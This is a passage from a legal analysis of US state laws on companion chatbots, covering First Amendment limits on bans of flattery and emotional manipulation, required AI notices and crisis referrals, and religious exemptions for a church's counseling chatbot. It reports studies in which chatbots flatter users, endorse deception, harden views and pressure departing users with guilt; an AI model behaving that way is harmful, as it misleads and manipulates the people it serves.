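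A challenger would ask the same questions about flattery. Coaches, grandparents, influencers and horoscopes also overpraise children, and no law stops them. Washington's legislature anticipated this argument by finding that companion chatbots, unlike video games, are "uniquely capable" of imitating affection and intimacy. The distinction is plausible, since a cartoon can't use a child's name or reply at two in the morning, but the legislature's finding is not itself evidence for it.

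The flattery rules are stricter in one way than California's video game law, which let parents buy any game for their children. SB 1119 lets parents change its time limits and turn on the chatbot's memory, but they cannot waive its rule on praise, even if they want an effusive reading tutor for a discouraged nine-year-old.

States will cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Texas age-check case, to argue for intermediate scrutiny. The law covered websites if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors, and the Court upheld it 6–3. It reasoned that Texas could keep such material from minors because they have no right to it, and that the age check burdened adults only incidentally.

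That reasoning helps the parts of these laws that deal with sexually explicit conversations, but it does not extend to flattery, because children have the same right to hear praise as to hear most other speech. A chatbot that tells a 13-year-old that it loves her may say nothing sexual, so *Paxton* does not clearly cover bans on simulated romance, although a court would be far more sympathetic to them than to a ban on praise.

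The committee staff who analyzed SB 1119 were more confident. They argued that the First Amendment does not protect the output of an AI that operates on its own, and that the bill mostly covers "abhorrent content" that a human adult would probably be liable for saying to a child. The first argument is the no-speaker position from *Garcia*, which no appeals court has adopted. The second is right for sexual solicitation and for encouraging suicide, but not for flattery, because an adult who tells a child that her drawing belongs in a museum has done nothing unlawful.

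A court could still apply intermediate scrutiny to a state's rules for minors if it followed Justice Kagan's suggestion in *Chiles* that some content-based but viewpoint-neutral rules deserve a more lenient test. SB 1119's clause would then have a fair chance, because it requires only reasonable measures and allows ordinary encouragement. AB 1064's clause would still be vulnerable because it favors one viewpoint, and because requiring a chatbot to be incapable of validation would probably have kept minors from using chatbots at all.

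### What the experiments show

The evidence on chatbot flattery is better than California's evidence in *Brown*, which mostly showed correlation. Several research teams have randomly assigned people to flattering and less flattering chatbots, so differences between the groups are likely to come from the flattery.

The California committee relied on a study by Myra Cheng and other Stanford computer scientists, published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers compared replies from 11 language models and from humans to people who asked for advice or described something they had done. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average than the humans did, including when users described deception or lawbreaking. In three experiments, 2,405 participants then read or received either affirming or more critical replies about a conflict with someone else. In one experiment, they discussed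 a real conflict of their own. Those who got affirming replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. They also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again, so an operator that removed the flattery might lose customers.

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. After a short conversation with a chatbot that validated their views, participants held those views more strongly and with more certainty. A chatbot that argued with them had the opposite effect. Participants thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one was biased.

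Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers, with an AI supplying further examples. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fit the person's existing guess, so people grew more confident without getting closer to the rule. People who received random examples that fit the true rule discovered it about five times as often.

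These studies show that flattery changes beliefs and intentions, at least briefly, but *Brown* requires more. The Court dismissed findings that children felt more aggressive for a few minutes after playing a violent game, because those effects were too small and too far from real harm. The same objection applies to questionnaire answers showing that people were less willing to apologize. The three studies also tested adults, while the new laws mostly protect children. No study has yet randomly assigned teenagers to a flattering chatbot for several months and recorded injuries, and an ethics board would be reluctant to approve one.

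According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one San Francisco psychiatrist has treated 15 patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, and OpenAI's data suggest that about 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without comparison groups, these figures don't show that chatbots caused the illness.

Rathje's results create another problem for a state because they show political persuasion. A government has no legitimate interest in making citizens less certain of their politics, so it cannot justify a ban with evidence that agreeable chatbots harden political views. A federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion about pornography in *American Booksellers v. Hudnut* (1985). It accepted Indianapolis's claim that pornography shapes how men treat women, but thought this only showed that the speech was powerful.

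Washington's rule about goodbyes has the most direct support. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells to chatbots on six popular companion apps and found that the chatbot responded with guilt, neediness or other emotional pressure in about two in five cases. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye, such as sending more messages, by as much as 14 times. Curiosity and anger kept people talking more than enjoyment did. The researchers measured the behavior Washington wants to prevent, staying after deciding to leave, so the state would not have to infer a distant injury from questionnaire answers. It would still need evidence about minors, and a court might ask how much harm a few extra messages do.

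### Vagueness

The Constitution's due process guarantee requires a law to tell people what it forbids and to give officials a standard for enforcing it. Courts apply that requirement more strictly to laws on speech, because speakers who are unsure what a law forbids will avoid lawful speech. In *Brown*, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, would have struck down the video game law on this ground alone. The two justices were also more open than the majority to the idea that interactive technology might affect children differently from books, so they might have been receptive to a clearly written chatbot law.

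"Excessive praise" is not a clear standard. "What a brilliant question!" would be excessive for a question about the time of day and perhaps fair for a good question about black holes. Teachers would disagree about where to draw the line. If 100,000 children in California used a chatbot, one negligent violation that affected all of them could bring penalties of up to $500 million, so a cautious operator might train its chatbot to be cold to every child. A federal court found a similar problem in Arkansas's law on addictive social media. In its testimony on the Washington bill, *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), Reason Foundation asked for testable requirements tied to concrete product features.

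Defenders can reply that laws often use words like "reasonable" and "excessive", and that California and Washington require only reasonable measures. An operator that tests for flattery and corrects what it finds has probably complied, even if some replies are still flattering, but it still has to know what to test for.

Drafters could define sycophancy as inconsistency, so that a chatbot fails if the facts in its replies change with the user's hopes. Testers would ask it the same factual question twice, once as a user who hopes for one answer and once as a user who hopes for the other. The girl who wants to stop her antidepressant and a girl who wants to keep taking hers should get the same facts about withdrawal, and the governor's admirers and critics should get the same rent figures. The rule would not cover the man with the failing marriage, because whether he should leave is not a factual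 question. An operator could run the test thousands of times before release, and SB 1119 already requires operators to assess risks and cite any public benchmarks they consulted.

No official would need to decide which answer was true, so most of the viewpoint problem would go away. But a chatbot that gave everyone the same wrong answer would pass. The rule would also probably remain content-based, because testers have to read the replies, and the state would still need evidence of harm.

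Drafters of a ban on emotional manipulation could follow the most concrete items on Washington's list, which depend on events that a transcript would show, such as a chatbot pleading when a user says goodbye or asks to delete an account. If they added an exception for fiction, the rule would not cover a character who pleads in a story the user asked for. Washington's House-passed text has no such exception, and its ban on imitating romance could apply when a 17-year-old rehearses a scene from *Romeo and Juliet* with a chatbot.

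## Required statements: AI reminders, crisis referrals and warning labels

A state can also require a chatbot's operator to add a statement, such as a reminder that the user is talking to a machine. Unlike the bans on flattery and manipulation, this removes nothing from the conversation, but the First Amendment also protects a speaker's choice to stay silent.

The dispute in *Garcia* over whose speech a chatbot produces matters less for required statements. Even if a chatbot's output is nobody's speech, the company that operates it has First Amendment rights, and a law that requires the company to display a notice compels it to speak.

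### What California and New York require

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the operator of a companion chatbot must do the following:

- If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, display a clear notice that it is not.
- Tell any user it knows to be a minor that the chatbot is AI, and by default repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break.
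- Maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line.
- State, wherever people can use the chatbot, that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors".

An operator without a protocol may not let its chatbot talk to users. Starting in July 2027, operators must also report their number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, and the office will publish the figures. In 2027, SB 1119 replaces the duties toward known minors. Its one-hour session limit means few children will talk long enough to see a three-hour reminder.

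New York requires AI reminders every three hours for adults as well as minors, while Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. According to MultiState, every state with a companion-chatbot law, including New York, requires operators to have a crisis protocol. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this requirement to users who threaten other people, and Georgia and Washington extend it to eating disorders.

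### Compelled speech and the *Zauderer* test

The Supreme Court's best-known compelled speech case is *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), which held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. The limit on compelled speech covers facts as well as beliefs. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. Although the figures were accurate, the Court applied demanding scrutiny because requiring a speaker to add words changes the content of the speech.

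*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set a much more lenient test for some commercial speech. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission because a seller has little First Amendment interest in withholding accurate facts about his own terms. Such a disclosure requirement stands if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not "unjustified or unduly burdensome".

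Courts and commentators disagree about how far the *Zauderer* test reaches. AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State Sponsored Speech* describes it as a rule about facts in advertisements that protects consumers from deception. Some appeals courts apply it more broadly. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit used it to uphold country-of-origin labels on meat, although the government did not claim that the labels prevented deception.

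The required statement must also be factual and uncontroversial. Courts have read "uncontroversial" to mean that no one disputes the statement in good faith on scientific grounds and that it is not part of an ongoing political or moral debate. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a required commercial statement that fails this condition, and they usually apply strict scrutiny if the speech is not commercial.

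### *NetChoice v. Weiser*

No court has ruled on a chatbot notice. The closest decision concerns a 2024 Colorado law that required social media platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state to give minors information, supported by research, about how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. Platforms could design their own method or use a pop-up that appeared after an hour's use in a day or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and reappeared every 30 minutes. Fines could reach $20,000 per violation, and each affected user counted as a separate violation.

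NetChoice sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the requirement on November 6, 2025, two months before it was due to take effect. Judge William Martínez explained why in the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

Colorado had argued that the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial, because users give up their attention and data in exchange for the service. Martínez answered that a court should examine the required statement itself, asking whether it is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive for making it. The warnings met none of these criteria, and he thought they forced companies to take a position on a contested social and scientific question.

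Applying strict scrutiny, Martínez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in informing young people about the risks. But he reasoned that Colorado could have offered platforms incentives to give the warnings voluntarily, or given the warnings itself. The state objected that a school lesson can't replace a notice that appears while someone is using the platform. Martínez found no evidence that the platforms' warnings would work better, and doubted that a small gain would justify the requirement.

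His test for commercial speech is open to criticism because almost no required statement would qualify for the lenient test if courts looked only at his factors. No tobacco company has an economic motive to print a cancer warning, and the lawyer in *Zauderer* had none to mention court costs. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, applied *Zauderer* to the federal government's picture warnings on cigarettes and upheld them.

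But Martínez's result does not depend on that step. Also in 2024, the Fifth Circuit treated the health warnings that Texas required on pornographic websites as commercial speech, but still blocked them because scientists disputed the warnings' claims.

Colorado has appealed, filing its opening brief in the Tenth Circuit on May 11, 2026, according to NetChoice. A bipartisan coalition of 18 attorneys general supported it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026) describes the law as letting platforms either explain how social media affects the brain or tell minors how long they have been online and when they are using the platform during sleeping hours. Martínez read the law as requiring the health information either way. If the Tenth Circuit adopts the more lenient reading, it will be considering a notice that states little more than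 the time spent, which is much closer to a chatbot reminder.

### The 2026 suits over warning labels

NetChoice has since challenged three more states' labels. MediaPost's *Minnesota Battles Big Tech Over Warning Labels For Social Media* (2026) reports that Minnesota's label applies to adults as well as children, and that the state wants it to appear every time someone opens a covered platform. According to NetChoice, which sued in April, users must also "affirm" that they understand the warning before they can continue. Hoggard's *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (2026) reported that by July 1 the law was on hold while the case continued.

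California's label tells children and teenagers that social media is "associated with" serious harm to mental health and has not been proved safe for them, according to the California Attorney General. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice asked a federal court in the autumn to strike down the label requirement, arguing that the state may not make companies "act as a mouthpiece" for the government.

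New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers platforms with potentially addictive features. These platforms must show the warnings unless they reasonably determine that a user is over 17, according to *Tech group challenges New York’s social media warning law* (2026). NetChoice sued on November 13 and relied on the Colorado ruling, Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports. By mid-November, no ruling had been reported in either the California or the New York case.

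The states describe the labels as ordinary public health measures, like the warnings on cigarettes. The attorneys general who support Colorado say that companies design social media to be addictive and that each additional hour online is associated with more severe symptoms of depression. MPR News (2026) reported that Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, a prevention nonprofit based in Minnesota, condemned the suit in that state as really about "Big Tech". The states can also argue that only they have both the opportunity and a reason to warn a child who is online late at night, because the companies profit from long sessions.

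NetChoice answers that a state with a view on social media should express it through its own channels and may not do "by 'warning label'" what it could not do by a ban. In its amended complaint against Minnesota, NetChoice adds that the state had already issued two very different versions of its warning. This supports the argument that the science is unsettled, though agencies also rewrite accurate warnings to make them clearer.

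California's wording is more careful than Colorado's because "associated with" describes a correlation, not a cause. But literal accuracy may not be enough in California's federal courts. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected a warning that the state knew the weedkiller glyphosate to cause cancer. The warning was true under the state's own definition, because one international agency had classed the chemical as a probable carcinogen. Most regulators disagreed, however, and the court thought the warning would mislead ordinary readers.

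A different California ruling favors the states. In August 2026, a judge refused to block a law restricting addictive feeds for minors, holding that a personalized feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Martínez had relied partly on the opposite view, that platforms express themselves by choosing what to show. A state could argue that a companion chatbot is also a mirror because it adapts every reply to the user. But the comparison is weaker because a chatbot writes new sentences instead of arranging existing posts.

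### Are the chatbot statements factual and uncontroversial?

"You are talking to an AI" is about as plain a fact as a state could require a company to disclose. Nobody disputes it in good faith, including people who think AI systems might be conscious. A required notice that the chatbot has no feelings would be open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about whether that is true.

The reminder to take a break is advice, because how long a person should talk to a chatbot is a matter of opinion. A notice that three hours have passed would be factual. The advice is mild, and California could replace it with the elapsed time and still largely serve the law's purpose.

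A crisis referral combines a fact, that the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline exists and answers calls, with advice that a particular user should call it. The law in *NIFLA* required clinics to advertise abortions, which they opposed, whereas few companies oppose suicide prevention.

The referral could be controversial in unusual cases. California lets doctors prescribe life-ending drugs to some terminally ill adults, and a patient who asks a companion chatbot about the procedure might see a hotline number as a judgment on a lawful choice. California does not classify these deaths as suicide, so an operator could reasonably conclude that SB 243 does not require a referral. But a filter that searches for talk of dying may not distinguish these patients from suicidal users.

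The notice about suitability for minors is the hardest to classify. Its use of "may" and "some" makes it almost impossible to prove false, but "suitable" is still a judgment. In 2009, in the case that became *Brown*, the Ninth Circuit rejected an "18" sticker on violent video games because the sticker no longer conveyed a fact once the court had struck down the ban on selling the games to minors. An operator that designed its chatbot for teenagers could object that California makes it cast doubt on its own product. The state could reply that the notice describes no particular harm and leaves the operator free to say that its chatbot is safe.

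SB 243's annual report raises fewer difficulties. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two California laws that required online companies to report on matters such as the risk of harm to children and their policies on hate speech, because the laws compelled opinions. SB 243 requires companies to report the number of crisis referrals, which is a fact, and to describe their own protocols, which is mostly factual.

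### Is a free conversation commercial speech?

A chatbot conversation about a divorce proposes no transaction, even if the user pays for the app. The operator's profit doesn't make the conversation commercial speech, since newspapers also make money. Colorado's argument that users exchange their data for the service would make nearly everything on the internet commercial speech, and it has already failed once. Some chatbot messages are commercial, such as a character's request that the user buy a subscription to keep talking.

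The state has a better argument for requiring a notice where the product is offered than during a conversation. An app store listing or sign-up page invites people to use a service, so a notice there that the companion is software resembles the disclosure about court costs that Zauderer's advertisement left out. The same notice three hours into a conversation is harder to treat that way. *Riley* held that when commercial and fully protected speech are "inextricably intertwined", courts should apply the stricter test to the whole.

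Whether a state can require an AI reminder may also depend on how a court classifies chatbot output. The reminder would look like a product label to a court that accepts the argument that nobody speaks through a chatbot. If the court instead treats the conversation as protected expression, the reminder would look more like a notice that the state requires a publisher to print in a novel.

An AI notice might survive even strict scrutiny. In a footnote to *Riley*, the Court wrote that a state could require fundraisers to disclose their professional status. Like an AI notice, that disclosure tells people what kind of speaker they are dealing with. The alternatives that counted against Colorado's law would also work less well here. A state can run a campaign about chatbots in general, but only the operator can tell a confused user that the companion they are talking to is not human. California's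 general notice is narrowly drawn because it applies only where a reasonable person would be misled. New York's reminders are broader, since they also go to people who chose an app that calls itself an AI on every screen.

Operators could still challenge which chatbots the law covers. SB 243 exempts a video game's chatbot only if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. An exemption that depends on topics can trigger strict scrutiny, as Virginia's exemptions for news and sports did in the social media case.

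### When reminders become too frequent

Even a factual commercial disclosure fails if it is unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA*, the Court also struck down a separate notice for unlicensed centers, partly because a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit applied the same limit to the health warnings San Francisco required on advertisements for sugary drinks. The warnings had to fill 20% of each advertisement, and the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work.

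A 13-year-old in Washington who talks to a companion chatbot from four o'clock to seven would see an opening notice, then reminders at five, six and seven. The reminders would add three lines to perhaps several hundred messages. Colorado's social media pop-up would have appeared five times in the same period. If the reminder is a line of text that she can ignore, hourly notices are probably far from an undue burden.

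Whether a required reminder is constitutional could depend on its form. A pop-up that the user must dismiss takes more attention than a banner, and a reminder in a voice conversation interrupts it for several seconds. The burden would be heaviest if the state required the chatbot to deliver the message in character, for example by making a detective in a murder mystery stop to explain that he is software. California's law requires the operator to give the notice but does not require the character to deliver it, so the operator can put it in a banner above the story. Its reminders for minors also apply only "by default", which suggests that users can turn them off.

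The state must also justify the interval. Most states with companion-chatbot laws consider three hours enough for minors, so a challenger could cite their choice much as the drinks companies cited the smaller warning. Washington could argue that children lose track of time more easily, but a study comparing the two intervals would help its case. Frequent notices may also be less effective because people learn to ignore them.

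Repeated reminders are harder to justify as a way to prevent deception, because a user who learns at four o'clock that the companion is an AI has probably not forgotten it by six. The later reminders are meant to interrupt the user's absorption in the conversation. That aim may well be legitimate, particularly for children, but a court that limits *Zauderer* to preventing deception would not accept it under the lenient test.

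### Referring a user or redirecting the conversation

An operator can show the hotline number beside the chatbot's reply and let the conversation continue, or it can make the chatbot refuse to discuss the subject and offer only the number. Refusal withholds replies that the user asked for, rather than just adding a statement from the operator. *Zauderer* concerns disclosures, so it would not support a law that required refusal.

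SB 243's hotline referral is a disclosure, but the law also requires a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". Read literally, that phrase could cover a scene from *Anna Karenina* or a reply to a man who wants to understand why his brother killed himself. A duty to prevent those conversations would be a content-based restriction, and California would need to show that a narrower rule, such as one against encouragement and instructions, would not protect users nearly as well.

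California can point out that it lets operators design the protocol, and that an operator may allow its chatbot to discuss grief and literature while refusing to describe suicide methods. But the threat of private suits may lead a cautious company to have its chatbot end any conversation that mentions suicide, including with people who wanted to talk before deciding whether to call anyone.

State courts could avoid much of the difficulty by reading "suicide content" to mean material that encourages or assists suicide. If a court instead struck down the duty to prevent suicide content, California would have a good argument under SB 243's severability clause for keeping the hotline referral in force.

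## Religious counseling by chatbot: when is an exemption owed?

Some operators will object to a chatbot law on religious grounds. They can concede that the state may enforce the law against everyone else and ask only for an exemption. Illinois exempts religious counseling from its act on AI therapy. The Illinois General Assembly defined such counseling as "counseling provided by clergy members, pastoral counselors, or other religious leaders". The leaders must be "acting within the scope of their religious duties", the services must be "explicitly faith-based", and nobody may present the services as therapy or clinical care.

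The definition does not mention software. Suppose the widow in Peoria belongs to a church with one pastor and 600 members. The pastor cannot stay up with every member who can't sleep, so the church offers a chatbot for what it calls pastoral counseling. The pastor wrote its instructions, gave it his sermons and the church's teachings on death, and reads the conversations every week. When the widow writes that she blames herself for her husband's death, the chatbot quotes a psalm, tells her that such guilt is common in grief, asks how she is sleeping, and offers a prayer.

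### Does the exemption already cover the chatbot?

The church may not need the exemption. Section 20(a) forbids offering therapy "to the public", and a chatbot open only to members is arguably not offered to the public. A court might disagree if anyone can join the church by filling out a form. The ban also covers only services meant to diagnose, treat or improve mental health. A chatbot that recited scripture and prayed would have a spiritual purpose, but this one asks about sleep and calls itself a counselor, so the state could reasonably say it is also meant to improve the widow's mental health.

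If the ban applies, the dispute is over whether a pastor "provided" counseling that a chatbot composed while he slept. Section 20(a) helps the church because it forbids companies to provide therapy "through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", which implies that someone can provide a service through a chatbot. The state would answer that a leader acts within his religious duties only when he acts in person, and that legislators who wanted to keep unregulated AI away from distressed people are unlikely to have exempted AI in the same statute. Both readings are plausible, but the church's is stronger because its pastor wrote the chatbot's instructions and reads the transcripts.

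The blogger levon003, in *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, concluded that spiritual support chatbots, such as an astrological adviser, remain legal in Illinois. That conclusion is too broad, because an app with no religious leader behind it does not fit the definition of religious counseling. Text With Jesus, which a software company launched in 2023, lets people exchange messages with AI versions of Jesus, Mary and other biblical figures. Its maker would have to argue that the app does not offer therapy. Magisterium AI, from the Catholic technology firm Longbeard, answers questions about Catholic teaching and cites church documents. Illinois would probably treat it as an educational resource, which the Act exempts separately if it is available to the public. Oddly, the Peoria church could not use that exemption, because its chatbot is for members only.

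Suppose from here on that Illinois reads the exemption to cover only human clergy and fines the church.

### *Smith* and neutral laws

The First Amendment protects the "free exercise" of religion, and for some decades the Supreme Court occasionally required states to excuse believers from ordinary laws. It largely stopped in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). A drug rehabilitation organization in Oregon had fired two counselors for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a Native American Church ceremony. The state denied them unemployment benefits, saying they had lost their jobs through misconduct, and later defended the denial on the ground that possessing peyote was a crime. Justice Scalia wrote, in a passage reprinted in Oregon State University's *Religious Freedoms*, that religious belief does not excuse anyone from a "valid and neutral law of general applicability". Legislatures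 may exempt believers from such laws, but the Constitution does not require them to.

A *generally applicable law* burdens religion only incidentally and makes no exceptions that undercut its purpose. If Illinois had banned AI therapy without exemptions, the church would almost certainly lose under *Smith*. The state would need only a rational basis for its law, and the tests in which chatbots mishandled suicidal messages would supply one. The importance of the night-time ministry to the church would not affect the outcome.

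*Smith* left the church two narrow arguments. One is that its case involves both religion and free speech. Scalia explained some of the older rulings as cases that combined religion with another right. Appeals courts disagree about whether the combination adds anything, and some ignore it. If the church's speech claim is valid, it does not need the religious one.

The other argument is that *Smith* does not govern a church's internal affairs. In *Hosanna-Tabor v. EEOC* (2012), the Court held that the government may not interfere with a church's choice of ministers, even through a neutral employment law. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Thomas has since argued for a broad version of this doctrine, known as church autonomy. The Peoria church might say that it has chosen to minister partly through a chatbot. But the Court was protecting the appointment of people who teach the faith, and Illinois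 would say that it is protecting the safety of the person being counseled. A judge seems unlikely to extend the doctrine to software.

### Laws that single out religion

*Smith* does not protect a law aimed at a religion. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), followers of Santeria, an Afro-Cuban religion that includes animal sacrifice, planned to open a church in Hialeah, Florida. The city council held an emergency meeting and then passed ordinances against ritual killing, with exceptions that let hunters, slaughterhouses and kosher butchers carry on as before. The Court unanimously struck down the ordinances.

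*Lukumi* gives the church in Peoria little help, because Illinois's legislators took care to protect clergy, and the Act's stated purposes include respecting access to "faith-based mental health support". *Lukumi* would matter more if a state banned chatbots that imitate Jesus but allowed ones that imitate Socrates or Daenerys Targaryen. It could also matter if officials enforced a neutral law with contempt for religion. In *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (2018), the Court ruled for a baker who had refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, because members of Colorado's civil rights commission had disparaged his faith.

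### Laws that exempt somebody else

The exceptions in the Illinois Act give the church a better argument. In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), the city had stopped sending foster children to a Catholic agency that would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents. The city's contract let a commissioner grant exceptions at her sole discretion. She had never granted one, but the Court held that her power to do so meant the policy was not generally applicable. All nine justices ruled for the agency.

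Illinois's regulator, IDFPR, has no power to grant individual exemptions. It sets each fine according to the harm and the circumstances, but a court would probably not treat that as a system of exemptions, since most regulators have the same discretion. *Fulton* would apply directly if IDFPR began sending letters that excused particular wellness apps.

The Illinois legislature wrote exceptions into the statute, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021) governs those. During the pandemic, California let no more than three households gather in a home, which prevented some people from holding prayer meetings and Bible studies, but it let shops, hair salons and cinemas bring more households together. By five votes to four, the Court blocked the limit for worship at home. It held that a rule triggers strict scrutiny whenever it treats "any comparable secular activity more favorably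 than religious exercise". Two activities are comparable if they pose similar risks to the interest the state asserts. SCOTUSblog called this the "most-favored-nation" theory of religious exemptions, after the trade-treaty clause that promises a country the best terms given to any other.

Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought California had done enough by treating religious and secular gatherings in homes alike. She accused the majority of requiring equal treatment for "apples and watermelons." Her objection would help Illinois, because almost any law looks unequal if a court compares activities loosely enough.

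### Does peer support undercut the Act?

The Act's exception for peer support may undercut the ban, depending on how Illinois describes the danger. The purpose clause refers both to unqualified providers and to "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". A peer supporter who has recovered from alcoholism may have no training in spotting suicide risk, and so poses the danger of an unqualified provider at least as much as the church's chatbot does. If the state defends the ban as protection from unqualified help, the exception undercuts the ban as applied to the church.

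Illinois would therefore rely on the danger specific to software. Unlike a chatbot, a peer supporter talks to only a few people, can hear alarm in a voice and is not trained to please. On this view the two are not comparable, and the church would have to identify secular software that the Act does not restrict.

The church can probably find comparable secular activity that the Act permits. The exception for self-help materials seems to cover a secular meditation app that talks to its users, provided the app does not claim to offer therapy. On the better reading of the Act, ChatGPT is also allowed to comfort the widow. If she can lawfully get consolation from ChatGPT but not from her own church's chatbot, *Tandon* looks like a good precedent for the church. The state would reply that the church could have the same freedom if it stopped calling its chatbot a counselor. That is a fair reply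 to a company choosing a marketing slogan, but it is harder to accept when the government is telling a church what it may call its ministry.

The church's case would be easier if Illinois relied instead on the other aim IDFPR announced, protecting the jobs of licensed providers, because volunteers who offer free peer support also compete with therapists.

If a court does apply strict scrutiny, *Tandon* requires a state that allows other activities with precautions to show that the religious one is more dangerous "even when the same precautions are applied". The published tests of chatbots in a crisis compared them with licensed therapists or clinicians' standards, not with peer supporters. The church could also offer to restrict its chatbot to adults and to send anyone who mentions suicide to a hotline and the pastor. Illinois would probably lose against a church that took these precautions.

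### The preschool case now before the Court

Lawyers disagree about how similar the exempted secular activity must be to the religious one. Some count only exceptions for comparable secular conduct. The law review article *Free Exercise's Lingering Ambiguity* describes another view, that a law must treat religion no worse than almost any secular activity. It illustrates the split with pharmacists who objected on religious grounds to a Washington State rule requiring them to dispense emergency contraceptives. A trial judge thought the rule was not generally applicable because of its secular exemptions, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed.

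The Supreme Court may settle the point by the summer of 2027, in *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy*. Colorado pays for children to attend preschools that agree not to discriminate, and it excluded Catholic preschools that would not enroll the children of same-sex couples on equal terms. The Tenth Circuit ruled for the state, reasoning that the rule "stays generally applicable" because Colorado law gave officials no room to make exceptions, according to the law blog Religion Clause (2025). The schools answer that Colorado lets other preschools give priority to children with disabilities or from poor families, as Whitehurst and Kunzelman (2026) report in *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program*.

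The Court agreed to decide whether a challenger must show either unfettered discretion or exemptions for "identical secular conduct", according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Grants Review on When Religious Schools Can Be Excluded* (2026). If so, the Peoria church can no longer rely on the exception for peer support, since a human volunteer's conversation is not identical to a chatbot's. Under a looser standard, three written exceptions may be enough. At the November 3 argument, the justices appeared likely to side with the schools, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools*.

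The justices will not overrule *Smith* in this case because they declined to hear that question. But five of them have criticized it or shown interest in reconsidering it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court to Hear Colorado Catholic Preschool Funding Fight*. If *Smith* fell, churches might be able to demand a strong justification for any chatbot law that substantially burdened their ministry, whether or not the law had exceptions.

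### Religious Freedom Restoration Acts

In many places a statute already gives churches that protection. Congress reacted to *Smith* by passing the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 by large majorities, according to Teaching American History's *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Smith*. Under the act, the government may not substantially burden a person's religious exercise, even through a generally applicable rule, unless the burden on that particular person passes strict scrutiny. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the government argued that drug laws could not work with exceptions, but the Court ruled for a small church that drank a hallucinogenic tea as a sacrament, partly because Congress had long allowed Native Americans to use peyote.

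The federal act does not apply to state law, because the Court held in *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997) that Congress had no power to impose it on the states. The act would protect the church if the Federal Trade Commission tried to shut down its chatbot, but it does not bind IDFPR.

Illinois passed its own version in 1998. It protects any act "substantially motivated by religious belief", so the church need not claim that its faith requires it to offer a chatbot. The law also applies to laws adopted later, including the therapy act. The church could raise it as a defense at an IDFPR hearing or sue in state court. The church could not ask a federal judge to enforce it, because in *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1984) the Supreme Court barred federal courts from ordering state officials to obey state law.

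In 2003, Illinois legislators amended the religious freedom act so that it would not stop Chicago from moving cemeteries to expand O'Hare Airport. They made no such exception for AI therapy, which weakens an argument the state might make, that legislators decided in the therapy act how much room to give religion and the older statute cannot add more.

The weakest part of the church's claim is that the law "substantially" burdens its religious exercise. Its pastor may still visit, telephone or write to the widow himself, so Illinois would argue that the chatbot is a convenience. The church would reply that one man cannot do this for 600 people, and that a fine of up to $10,000 per violation is a heavy penalty for using a chatbot to try. A judge could rule for either side. An elderly congregation in a rural county with no resident pastor would have a stronger claim than one with a large staff.

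If the church shows a substantial burden, it should win as long as its chatbot serves adults and the pastor supervises it. Illinois already allows religious counseling by people with no clinical training, and it could require supervision and crisis referrals instead of banning the chatbot, so the state would have a hard time arguing that a ban is necessary. The result might be different if the chatbot counseled 13-year-olds and nobody at the church read the conversations.

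Roughly thirty states have statutes like this one, including Tennessee and Idaho. Nevada, Maine, New York and California do not, so a church there would depend mainly on the First Amendment and the state constitution.

### Who may ask for the exemption

The church has the most obvious claim, but IDFPR might prefer to fine the software company that built the chatbot and also "provides" it. If the company has no religious beliefs, it has no religious exercise of its own to protect. It could assert the church's rights, as the beer vendor in *Craig v. Boren* asserted her customers' rights, and a court would probably find the company's and church's interests closely enough aligned. It would be safer for the church to join the suit.

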